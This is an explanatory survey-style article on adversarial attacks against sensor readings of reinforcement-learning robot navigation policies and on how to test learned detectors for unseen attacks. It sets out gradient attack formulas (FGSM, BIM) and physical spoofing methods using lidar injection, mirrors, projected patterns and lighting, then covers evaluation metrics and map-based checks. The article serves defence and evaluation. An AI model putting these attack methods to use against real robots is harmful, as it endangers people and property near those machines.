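# Learned Detection of Unknown and Changing Attacks on Reinforcement-Learning Robot Navigation

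## How can altered sensor readings mislead a learned navigation policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a score, and over many attempts learns to favour the actions that score well. Engineers use it to teach robots to drive down corridors, avoid obstacles and reach a goal without writing every driving rule by hand. Training produces a policy, which is a function that turns each sensor reading into a movement. This function is now usually a neural network.

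A robot with a learned navigation policy acts on its sensor readings, so an attacker who alters them can make it swerve, stop or crash without changing the policy. One defence is a detector, which examines each reading or short run of readings and decides whether to raise an alarm. Some detectors follow rules and thresholds that an engineer chose, while others learn from data. Designers of learned detectors hope they will also catch unknown attacks, which differ in some identifiable way from everything used to build the detector. Whether they can depends largely on what an attacker can change and how that change spreads through the robot.

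### One step of the control loop

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) uses a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled research robot. Its laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in 360 directions, about seven times a second. The policy receives 36 of those distances and a camera image shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, then outputs a command. For a wheeled robot, the command is typically a forward speed and a turning rate, which the motor controller converts into wheel speeds. This process repeats with each new scan. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot moves about 3 centimetres between scans.

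(The attack in that paper is a backdoor: the attacker tampers with training so that a visual trigger later sets off bad behaviour. An observation attack, by contrast, leaves the policy alone and changes only its input.)

In reinforcement learning, the state is the full situation at one moment, including the robot's true position and everything around it. The observation is what the sensors deliver. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) notes that the two may differ, for instance because a sensor is imprecise. An action is the move that the policy selects, and the reward is the score for that move. In the survey's running example, a car gains reward for getting closer to its destination and loses it for hitting another car or the guardrail.

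Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$\mathcal{R}_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k},\qquad 0\le\gamma<1$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Two estimates of the return matter here because attackers also use them. The value function $V$ predicts the return from the present situation if the robot follows its policy. The Q-function $Q$ predicts the return if the robot first takes a given action and then follows its policy.

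Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem as a partially observable decision process, in which the robot receives only observations of the state and never the state itself. An attacker can mislead the robot by altering these observations so that they no longer match the state.

### The observation attack and its budget

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, give a compact definition. Let $o_t$ be the true observation at time $t$. The attacker may replace it with any $\hat{o}_t$ from the set

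$$\mathcal{B}(o_t)=\{\hat{o}_t : \lVert \hat{o}_t-o_t\rVert_n<\varepsilon\}$$

The policy $\pi$ then computes its action from $\hat{o}_t$ instead of $o_t$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the subscript $n$ denotes the norm used to measure distance. Many tests use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change in any single number, so every laser reading may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once.

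An attack budget $\varepsilon$ means little without its units. If the software scales laser ranges so that 1 stands for 3.5 metres, a budget of 0.05 allows a shift of up to 17.5 centimetres on each beam. The same 0.05 allows a different kind of change when applied to pixel brightness or a walking robot's joint angles, so comparing $\varepsilon$ across papers does not show which attacker had more freedom.

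How does the attacker choose among the permitted changes? The textbook answer is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let $a$ be the action that the policy prefers on the true observation, and let the loss $L(o,a)=-\log \pi(a\mid o)$ measure how unlikely the policy makes that action. The gradient $\nabla_o L$ gives, for every input number, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The method moves every number by the full budget in that direction:

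$$\hat{o}=o+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(o,a)\big)$$

A simple example shows why aimed changes work so much better than random noise. If a policy's preference for left over right is a weighted sum of 36 laser ranges, with every weight 0.5 in size, then shifting each range by 0.05 in the harmful direction moves the sum by 36 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.9. Shifting each by 0.05 in a random direction typically moves it by about 0.15, because most of the changes cancel. The advantage of aimed changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is a factor of 6 for 36 ranges and 84 for the 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 grey image. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Wu and colleagues likewise attribute their sensitivity to a strong dependence on local gradients, which the nonlinear layers amplify.

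The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$\hat{o}^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{o,\varepsilon}\Big(\hat{o}^{(k)}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\hat{o}} L(\hat{o}^{(k)},a)\big)\Big),\qquad \hat{o}^{(0)}=o$$

The clip operation keeps each number within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Because a network's response is nonlinear, the most harmful direction may change as the reading is altered. Iteration recomputes this direction at each step, so it usually finds a stronger attack within the same limit, but it requires more computation per reading.

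### Attacks built for policies

FGSM and BIM come from work on image classifiers, where the attacker wants a wrong label. An attacker targeting a robot wants a low return and causes wrong actions to get it. Xiong and colleagues tested four families of attack designed to lower the return in different ways.

The opposite attack searches the permitted set for the observation that pushes the action furthest from the policy's original action. It requires only the policy. The Q-function attack searches for the observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest predicted return, minimising $Q(o_t,\pi(\hat{o}_t))$. It can ignore large but harmless deviations, but its effectiveness depends on the accuracy of the Q-function.

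In the optimal attack, the attacker uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy, which chooses perturbations that make the victim's return as small as possible. In the enchanting attack, a planner works out a sequence of harmful movements. The attacker then looks for the perturbation that brings the victim policy's output closest to the first movement, and replans at the next step.

An attacker can also hold back any of the four attacks until the robot is vulnerable. Xiong and colleagues triggered the perturbation only when $V(o_t)$ fell below a threshold, for example when a running robot was already close to falling. This timing does more harm with fewer altered readings, and it leaves a detector fewer of them to find.

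The attacks targeted simulated walking robots. Xiong and colleagues reported the total rewards below for a two-legged walker at $\varepsilon=0.1$ with no defence running. TD3 and PPO are two common algorithms for training a policy.

| Condition | Policy trained with TD3 | Policy trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 4,700 | about 4,000 |
| Opposite attack | 751 | 241 |
| Q-function attack | 478 | 3,510 |
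| Optimal attack | 187 | −38 |
| Enchanting attack | 762 | 1,582 |

The Q-function attack had an unusually uneven effect, severely degrading one walker's performance but barely affecting the other's. This is probably because TD3 learns a Q-function during training, whereas PPO does not, so an attacker has to estimate one separately. A policy that withstands one family of attacks can still fail badly under another.

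*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives more direct evidence about navigation than simulated falls do. It describes an attack on a real wheeled robot, a ROSMASTER R2, as it drove 300-step segments of an indoor track. One network compressed the camera image into 128 numbers. A policy trained on the robot itself used these numbers, along with the measured forward speed and turning rate, to set throttle and steering. The attackers trained a substitute for this policy on recorded drives, then used the substitute's gradients instead of the policy's own to perturb all 130 inputs with a budget of 0.1.

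The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked segments. It stayed on the track in all 20 attack-free segments from the same sessions and in all 5 segments with random perturbations of the same size. Five segments is a small control group, and the experimenters ran the conditions in blocks instead of alternating them, so drift in the robot or the room could have affected the results. However, the drift would have to be large to explain 17 out of 19. The result also fits the arithmetic above, where the harm depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

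### Changes inside the robot and changes in the world

The attack in the track experiment was digital. The sensor and camera worked normally, and the attack altered their readings before they reached the policy. Outside a laboratory, an attacker would need access to the robot's software or network to do this. With that access, software can adjust every number separately and precisely, so a small budget $\varepsilon$ is a fair description of the attack.

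An attacker with this kind of access can do damage even by altering few readings. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026), a ground robot and a drone located themselves outdoors by matching camera frames against 500 stored images. The cameras captured ten frames a second, and the experimenters injected altered data once a second. Position error, measured against GPS on six routes, grew under every form of the attack. The experiments tested only the image matching that supplies a position and did not include a reinforcement-learning policy.

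A physical attack changes the signals that reach the robot's sensors without tampering with its computer. The attacker may shine a laser into the scanner, set up a mirror, or display a pattern that confuses depth estimation. Counterfeit satellite signals can also shift the position that a receiver reports while the receiver works as designed, though indoor robots mostly don't use satellite positioning. A small perturbation budget describes these attacks poorly, because a phantom wall changes some of the beams by metres and leaves the rest unchanged. The attacker is limited instead by optics and geometry, including where the device can stand, how much of the sensor's view it covers, and how long it keeps working as the robot drives past.

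Researchers have studied attacks on laser scanners the most. Many robots find their position by SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which aligns each new scan with earlier ones and infers the robot's movement from the fit. Earlier attacks that injected false laser returns worked mainly in bare surroundings, because walls, corners and furniture provide many true points for aligning the scans. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) shaped and moved the false points so that the errors accumulated in one direction. They simulated an attacking device at 100 places along each of three recorded courses. On average, the new method caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for a static false wall.

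They also attacked a real scanner indoors and report a success rate close to 100% against three SLAM programs. They got that figure by running each program 100 times on recorded data with different random seeds, so it is stronger evidence that the programs fail reliably on those recordings than of how often a new physical attack would succeed. The attacker has to know the route and the scanner's scan pattern. Newer scanners that randomise their pulse timing may resist the attack.

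A mirror bypasses that protection because the false points come from the scanner's own pulses. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDrift*, drove an electric wheelchair past a moving full-length mirror, using a modern automotive scanner that recognises its own pulses. The three SLAM programs misjudged the position by 3.46, 4.77 and 6.03 metres. When the team separated the mirror's two effects in simulation, hiding real objects caused position errors of 0.13 to 0.24 metres, while the reflected ghost points alone caused errors of 2.2 to 3.3 metres. However, most of the benefit of placing the mirror carefully disappeared when it was more than 3 metres from the route, and wind forced the team to move it by hand.

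Mirrors can also hide particular objects or make false ones appear. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to make a traffic cone disappear from the obstacle map of a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. A different mirror arrangement made the car's object detector report a nonexistent vehicle with up to 74% confidence, and the car, driving itself at 8 km/h, stopped for it. Yahia and colleagues note that the planning software worked as designed, given the data it received.

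These three experiments attacked mapping and localisation programs and a conventional driving system, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Extending their results to a learned policy is therefore an inference, but a plausible one. Many navigation policies receive the distance and direction to the goal, which the software computes from the robot's estimated position. An error of 3 metres in that position, more than the width of most corridors, would send the robot towards the wrong place even if every laser range were correct. A policy that reads the scan directly would receive the ghost points. Only a test on a policy can show how badly it would then drive.

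Repeating patterns can make a stereo camera misjudge distance. The camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, finds each point of one picture in the other, and computes distance from the point's sideways shift. Closer objects shift more. A point on a striped fence has several possible matches. If the stripes repeat every $s$ pixels, shifts of $d$ and $d+s$ match about equally well, and choosing the wrong one gives a wrong distance.

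*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida announcement from September, reports that this weakness affects several sensors and both classical algorithms and learned models. Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Rampazzi stressed that ordinary fences can cause the same error without an attacker. The announcement gives no error rates, and the paper is due at a security conference in November.

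A small, well-placed pattern can reportedly be enough to mislead depth estimation, but its structure matters. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that plain repetition inside a small patch had almost no effect, with a patch 7 metres away estimated at 7.1 metres. Only patterns with more structure worked. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an object in a computed camouflage texture and found that a downstream driving system missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. Most of this work focuses on cars. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used a ground robot, but mounted the cameras 1.8 metres up to match a typical SUV. This attack also targets depth estimation, and a robot whose policy takes a depth image as its observation would inherit the error.

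The physical attack that comes closest to targeting the navigating agent uses only indoor lighting. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) tested it on two learned navigation models, SPOC and FLaRe, across three tasks. Lighting tuned against the models succeeded in 47.27% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and task. Random brightness changes succeeded in 12.20% to 75.00%, which is a problem for anyone building a detector because people switch lights on and off all day.

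### Why one false reading leads to another

Altering one of a robot's sensor readings can affect every later reading, including those the attacker never touches. The observation $o_t$ determines the action $a_t=\pi(o_t)$, which helps determine the next state $s_{t+1}$, from which the robot takes its next observation $o_{t+1}$. By contrast, when an image classifier mislabels one photograph, the error does not affect how it labels the next.

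The immediate effect of a false scan is usually small. If it makes the robot turn at half a radian per second for a single step of a seventh of a second, the robot's heading is off by about 4 degrees, which puts it 7 centimetres to one side after a metre. When later scans show the wall slightly closer than it should be, a competent policy steers back. Localisation recovers in much the same way. Nagata and colleagues note in *MirrorDrift* that later observations often correct a disturbance confined to one scan, so they designed theirs to persist.

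A sustained attack overcomes the robot's corrections because each new false reading arrives before the robot has undone the effect of the last. On the indoor track in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the median attacked segment lasted 93 steps, so the robot drifted out of its lane over dozens of decisions. An attack can also exploit timing. One version of the attack in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* switches the lights at the moments that most increase the heading error, which made it more effective even where constant lighting had done little.

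Once the robot is off course, the attacker may not need to do anything more. If the robot ends up very close to a wall and was seldom there in training, its policy may perform poorly even though its scans are accurate. Wu and colleagues list this as a weakness of neural networks, whose performance can fall sharply when the data differ from the training data. The accurate readings just before a collision can then look more unusual than the altered reading that led to it.

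## What makes an attack unknown, and how is detection measured?

Most defences for deep reinforcement learning target particular attacks and often fail on unseen or altered ones, according to Wu and colleagues. For a detector trained on FGSM, an unseen attack may be a slightly stronger FGSM or something very different, such as a mirror placed beside the corridor. Detecting the stronger FGSM is only weak evidence that the detector would also catch the mirror.

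### Ways an attack can be new

An attack is always unknown in some particular respect, and a test result means little until the tester names it.

| What is new | Used to build the detector | Met in use |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | FGSM on laser ranges, ε = 0.05 | FGSM on laser ranges, ε = 0.1 |
| Algorithm | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | Optimal attack, ε = 0.05 |
| Sensor | Altered laser ranges | Altered camera images |
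| Aim or timing | Steady attack that steers the robot into walls | Brief attack that stops it in doorways |
| Environment | Attacks in one office | The same attacks in a warehouse |
| Attacker's knowledge | Attacks aimed only at the policy | Attacks that also keep the detector's score low |

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) formally defines unforeseen attackers in a way that suits changes in attack strength. Let $S(x)$ be the set of altered versions of the input $x$ that the defender prepared for, and let $T(x)$ be the set that the attacker can produce. The attacker is foreseen if $T(x)\subseteq S(x)$, and unforeseen if $T(x)$ strictly contains $S(x)$. For example, if the defender prepared for ε = 0.05, an attacker with ε = 0.1 is unforeseen, because it can produce every altered input the defender prepared for and others besides.

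This definition suits models that must answer correctly under attack, but it works poorly for detectors. The optimal attack at ε = 0.05 uses the same set of perturbations as FGSM, so it counts as foreseen. Yet FGSM always uses the full budget, so a detector trained on it gets examples only from the corners of that set. A weaker attack also counts as foreseen, although smaller changes are often harder to detect. If the attacker projects a phantom wall instead, neither attack's set contains the other's, and the definition doesn't determine whether the new attack is foreseen.

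A claim about unseen attacks can also be narrower than it sounds. *ASGARD* (2026) trained a drone defence only on attacks on the pitch command, then tested it on attacks on roll, thrust and gain. The drone completed 77% of missions with this defence and 49% with ARMOR, a rival defence. That is a real improvement on new channels, but the attacks altered the drone's commands, not its observations, and the test did not cover a new kind of sensor or a new place.

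Aim and timing can change even when the attacker keeps the same equipment. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces each attack from the sensor to its consequence. Hiding an object from a laser scanner leads to a collision if the attack is almost continuous while the target is close and moving. A moderately continuous attack is enough to push SLAM off course. Testers can vary such conditions deliberately. *ATLAS* (2026), for example, adds emulated laser attacks to 195 recorded drives, either inserting phantom objects of 100 to 1,000 points or removing sectors of the scan. Both kinds of attack start and build up on the same schedule, so differences in timing don't affect the comparison.

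Xu and Li (2026), in *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks*, distinguish natural drift (such as an ageing sensor), inputs outside the training data (such as readings from a new device) and inputs that an attacker has optimised to cause failure. All three can raise a detector's score, but only the last requires an attacker. A detector that raises an alarm at every scan in an unfamiliar warehouse will also flag every attack there, so the tester needs attack-free drives in the same warehouse for comparison. Xu and Li also treat results against attackers who ignore the detector as a baseline, because an attack adapted to the detector may do much better.

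Whether an attack is new to the detector is separate from whether it changes during use. A mirror that the designers never considered is new, but it may stay in place all day. An FGSM attack that ramps from ε = 0.01 to 0.1 over a minute changes constantly, but it is not new to a detector trained at all of those strengths. Testers measure detection of new attacks by withholding them from training, and detection of changing attacks by playing each one in its true order and reporting the detection rate at each stage. The order matters. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported that the leading detectors of the time failed on disturbances correlated over time, which the usual test scenarios had left out.

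### Leaving one attack family out

The most direct test is to train a detector without one family of attacks and see whether it still detects that family. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) did this with recorded network packets from a gas pipeline's control system, which contained 35 attack types in seven categories. For each of three learned detectors, the team left one category at a time out of training and measured how well the detector found attacks in that category.

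A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, detected 97.8% of malicious parameter commands when its training data included them and 2.2% when it did not. A random forest also detected every malicious function code without having trained on any. Results need to be reported separately for each attack family because an average would hide this difference.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran a stricter version on office-style network traffic and compared it with the popular shortcut of slightly altering known attacks and treating them as new. Zaro set every detector's threshold for 1% false alarms and averaged the results over five training runs.

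| Detector | Known attacks | Known attacks, altered to evade it | Families absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Small convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Small transformer network | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

A detector's performance on altered attacks poorly predicts its performance on new attack families. XGBoost and the random forest detect altered attacks equally well, but XGBoost detects only about half as many attacks from new families. Neither Kus and colleagues nor Zaro tested robots, so their percentages do not apply to navigation, but the test design does.

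Drawing the line between attack families takes judgement. All four of Zaro's detectors caught every flooding attack launched from many machines at once, even when training left that family out. Zaro plausibly attributes this to the training data still containing flooding attacks from single machines, which look similar. FGSM and BIM are also similar, so BIM is barely unknown to a detector trained on FGSM.

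Chance in training also affects the results. The transformer network caught 88.2% of one withheld family in one training run and none of it in the other four. Someone who trained the network only once could therefore conclude either that it detects most of that family or that it detects none of it. The family had only 221 test samples per run.

The withheld family must also stay out of tuning. If designers try ten network sizes and keep the one that scores best on the withheld attack, they have used that attack to build the detector. The threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm, must also be set without the withheld family. Zaro set it on separate attack-free data, at the value that only 1% of clean scores exceeded. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark built around a simulated lunar lander, set one detector's threshold more cautiously, at the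 highest score on clean data. The drone experiment in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which is not tied to a particular false-alarm rate.

The reliability of a threshold set on clean data depends on how well those data represent the conditions the detector will face. With 1,000 clean readings, the 1% threshold depends on the ten most unusual, and all ten may come from the same glass door. Conditions also change over time. When Zaro set the threshold on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

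### Why random splits inflate scores

Many detectors examine a short window of readings instead of a single one. If a window holds $L$ readings and the next starts $s$ readings later, the two share a fraction

$$\frac{L-s}{L}$$

of their contents. For ten-reading windows that advance by one reading, that is 90%. Suppose a tester shuffles all the windows and puts a random 20% into the test set. Both immediate neighbours of a test window land in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The other 96% of test windows have a near-copy in the training set, so the detector can score well by remembering.

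Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how the choice of test split affects results for models that locate a person in a mine from a phone's magnetic sensor. Across 112 matched configurations, median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on a phone absent from training, and 0.532 for a new person carrying a new phone. Among configurations that didn't fail everywhere, a model's rank under the random split had essentially no relation to its rank on new phones or people, so the random split didn't help to choose a model either.

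Assigning whole episodes to either training or testing prevents this, because neighbouring windows then stay together. Training and testing should also use different places, because two separate drives down one corridor produce similar scans. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that over 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, lay within 5 metres of a training sample. The accuracy of some map-predicting methods fell by more than 45 points on a 100-point scale when training and testing used separate areas.

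Even with a clean split, counting each window as an independent test overstates the amount of evidence. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, studied recordings from wearable motion sensors and found that overlapping the windows by 75% produced almost four times as many test results but less than twice as much information. In their simulations, a standard calculation that ignored the overlap found a difference between two equally good models 16.9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A claim about future drives based on 10,000 windows from 20 drives has a sample size of 20.

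### What the metrics measure

Most detection metrics use four counts. True positives (TP) are attacked readings that raise an alarm, and false negatives (FN) are attacked readings that do not. False positives (FP) are clean readings that raise an alarm, and true negatives (TN) are clean readings that do not.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of attacked readings that raise an alarm |
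| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of clean readings that raise an alarm |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that are real |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | A single score that is low if either part is low |

All of these depend on the threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked reading scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The area includes thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be usable. In Zaro's test, XGBoost had an area of 0.949 on a withheld family of network scans but caught only 10% of them at 1% false alarms, because most of the scans scored higher than most clean traffic but lower than the top-scoring 1% of it. *Dos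 and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends considering the curve only up to a false-alarm rate the operator could tolerate.

Delay to alarm is the time from the first altered reading to the first alarm. The average delay leaves out missed attacks, so a detector that catches only blatant attacks can have a very short average. An evaluation should therefore report the share of missed attacks alongside the average delay.

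Detector scores can also drift over an episode without any attack, which can distort the comparison. If every test attack starts halfway through, a detector whose score always rises over time will appear to work. Mittag and colleagues remove this advantage by comparing scores after the attack begins with clean scores from the same time steps. Readings after an attack ends need their own category, because an alarm while the robot is still off course is arguably late detection rather than a false alarm. Measuring the false-alarm rate on episodes with no attack avoids this ambiguity.

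### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot takes 10 readings a second, which makes 36,000 in an hour, and an attacker alters 50 of them. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate produces:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 50 ≈ 48
- false alarms: 0.01 × 35,950 ≈ 360

Only about 12% of the alarms are real, the F1 score is 0.21, and a false alarm occurs every ten seconds on average. The same detector would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean readings. The difference comes entirely from the proportion of attacks. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.13% for even half of the alarms in the robot's hour to be real.

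Security researchers call neglecting this proportion the base-rate fallacy, and Stefan Axelsson warned about it in intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most learned intrusion detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%.

The robot could reduce false alarms by acting only after three alarms in a row. If errors were independent, three consecutive clean readings would all raise alarms with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, so the robot would act on a false alarm about once every 28 hours.

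Sensor errors are not independent. A glass door that confuses the scanner stays in view for many scans, and overlapping windows feed the same odd reading to the detector repeatedly. Shi and colleagues point to the same two causes, persistent errors and shared data, in their recordings. Suppose, for illustration, that after one false alarm the next clean reading has an 80% chance of raising another. The hour still contains 360 false alarms, but in about 72 runs averaging five readings each. Of these runs, 64% last for at least three readings, so the three-in-a-row rule still produces about 46 false alarms an hour. This is a useful reduction, but it is over a thousand times the rate calculated for independent errors. Running the complete rule on whole clean episodes and counting the false alarms gives a reliable figure.

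Waiting also delays the alarm, which comes at the earliest with the third altered reading, 0.2 seconds after the first. In that time, a robot moving at 0.2 metres per second travels 4 centimetres, and a drone moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres. An attack that never alters more than two readings in a row may never trigger the rule.

### Collisions and completed courses

A detection rate counts every altered reading equally, although some do more harm than others. Missing the Q-function attack on the PPO walker would have mattered little, because it barely slowed the robot. But a detector could catch 95% of altered readings and still let a robot fall down a staircase if the few it misses turn the robot towards the stairs. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, make the general point that testers have to judge an attack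 on a controller inside its feedback loop.

In the 2022 drone experiment, attacks cut course completion from 97% to 35%, and the two proposed detectors classified 80% and 91% of samples correctly. Those accuracies do not measure how many of the failed flights a detector would have saved, because that depends on whether the alarm came early enough to stop the drone.

Counting collisions alone is not enough either, because a robot can avoid crashing by never moving. When ARMOR faced thrust attacks in the *ASGARD* tests, only 10% of missions ended in a crash, but another 40% failed in some other way, and only 50% succeeded.

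A full test therefore reports collisions and completed courses for all four combinations of attack or no attack and detector on or off. The attack-free runs with the detector on show how much false alarms hurt performance. Suppose a drone stops at its first alarm, and its detector takes 10 readings a second, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The drone would finish a 20-second flight only 13% of the time. With the clustered errors from the example above, it would finish about 67% of the time, because the same number of false alarms would be grouped into fewer bursts.

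## What do rules, thresholds and attack trees catch?

Rules and thresholds rely only on facts about the robot and its surroundings, so an engineer can write them without recording any attacks. For example, the scanner has a maximum range, the motors limit the robot's speed, and the walls stay where they are. A reading that contradicts one of these facts should raise an alarm, whether the cause is FGSM, a mirror or anything else. Rules and thresholds miss any attack that doesn't violate a fact the engineer wrote down.

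An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. Engineers use it while designing a robot to decide which defences are worth their cost. It does not process the robot's readings, so it never raises an alarm by itself.

### Rules about possible readings

The simplest rule is a range limit. If a scanner can measure distances from 0.12 to 3.5 metres, a reading of 9 metres points to a fault in the scanner, wiring or software, or to an attacker who doesn't know the sensor. An attacker who knows the limits can easily stay within them, for example by adding a phantom wall 1 metre away. The budget of 0.05 in the earlier example lets an attacker shift each beam's reading by up to 17.5 centimetres, which can take it out of range only if it was already that close to a limit.

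A speed limit compares consecutive readings. The TurtleBot3 moves about 3 centimetres between scans, so its estimated position should not jump by 3 metres. But an attacker who spreads the same 3 metres over a minute moves the estimate by only 5 centimetres per second, a quarter of the robot's own speed. The rule also works poorly on single beams, because a beam can legitimately jump from 1 metre to 3 when the robot turns past a door frame.

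A robot can also check its sensors against each other. If the wheels have turned far enough to move the robot 10 centimetres but the laser scans indicate that it moved 40, at least one measurement is wrong. Deciding which one requires a third measurement or a reason to trust one of the two. In an unreviewed student report, *Autonomous Path Planning Under Cyber Attacks*, Le and Letherbarrow (2019) fed false position data to a TurtleBot3 Burger and based the defence on a group of sensors that they assumed were secure. That assumption may fail if the attacker can access the robot's software, which receives the data from every sensor.

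Other vehicles can provide the second measurement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compared a car's laser scan with scans from its neighbours. They reasoned that a spoofing device can target only one scanner at a time, so its false points will be missing from the other scans. In a driving simulator, their method correctly identified phantom obstacles, hidden obstacles and objects shaped to escape detection. It assumes at most one attack at a time and correct vehicle positions, and it works best when a neighbour can see the same area. A flat mirror would undermine the comparison, because every scanner facing it measures ghost points in the same place.

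A robot on its own can compare each laser scan with the one before. If it drives 3 centimetres towards a wall, the wall should be 3 centimetres closer. An object that appears 1 metre ahead, in space that was empty one scan earlier, is suspicious because a real object would have to travel there, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers only about 21 centimetres between scans. This rule can miss a phantom that emerges from behind a corner, as a real person would. It can also catch a stationary phantom wall only in the scan where the wall first appears, because each later scan is consistent with the one before.

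### Comparing the scan with a map

A stored map closes the second gap because the attack on the scanner does not alter it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults*, used a map to check both the laser scan and the robot's estimated position. The method works as follows:

1. The software estimates the robot's position from sensors other than the scanner. It keeps a separate estimate for each group of sensors, so one bad sensor does not spoil them all.
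2. For each estimate, it places an imaginary scanner at that position on the map. Every beam starts at the maximum range. The software then goes through the points on the map and keeps the closest one in each direction, leaving a direction empty if it contains none. The result is a predicted scan.
3. It finds the shift that best aligns the real scan with the predicted one. This shift measures how far the position estimate is from the position that the scanner supports.
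4. If the aligned scans fit well and the shift is small, the software keeps the position estimate. If they fit well only after a large shift, it discards the estimate.
5. If they fit badly even after the best shift, the software stops trusting the whole scan. It divides the scan into sectors, removes one sector from both the real and the predicted scan, and aligns them again. It tries the sectors in turn until removing one brings the fit within the limit, then ignores that sector and repeats the position check with the rest.

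The fit in step 3 has a precise definition. The software divides the space into cells and summarises the predicted points in each cell by their mean $q$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how widely and in which directions they spread. For $n$ real points $p_i$ and a shift $r$, the score is

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(p_i-r-q_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(p_i-r-q_i)\Big)$$

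A point exactly at its cell's mean adds 1 to the score, and a point far from the mean adds almost nothing. A perfect fit of $n$ points therefore scores $n$, and the misfit is $n-\mathcal{L}(r)$. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at the largest misfit that sensor noise alone could cause.

This limit grows with the number of points in the scan, but a narrow phantom affects only a few of them. Suppose noise can add up to 0.1 per point to the total and typically adds 0.05. For a scan with 360 points, the limit is 36. A phantom that fills eight beams adds at most 8, and noise on the other 352 adds about 18, so the total is at most about 26, which is below the limit. Missing the phantom may do little harm to the position estimate, because eight points out of 360 have little influence on the best shift. But a policy that reads the scan directly would still receive the phantom.

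Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery drone with a laser scanner and two inertial navigation units, which track position from the drone's own motion. They shifted one unit's position estimate by 20 metres. In a second scenario, they also added a phantom obstacle to the laser scan. The software rejected the altered unit, kept the other one and removed the sector of the scan that contained the phantom. The drone avoided every obstacle, while a drone that relied only on the altered unit entered the unsafe area. These results show that the steps can work together. However, a 20-metre error is easy to notice, and the comparison drone had no defence at all. Zhang and colleagues reported flight paths but not detection or false-alarm rates.

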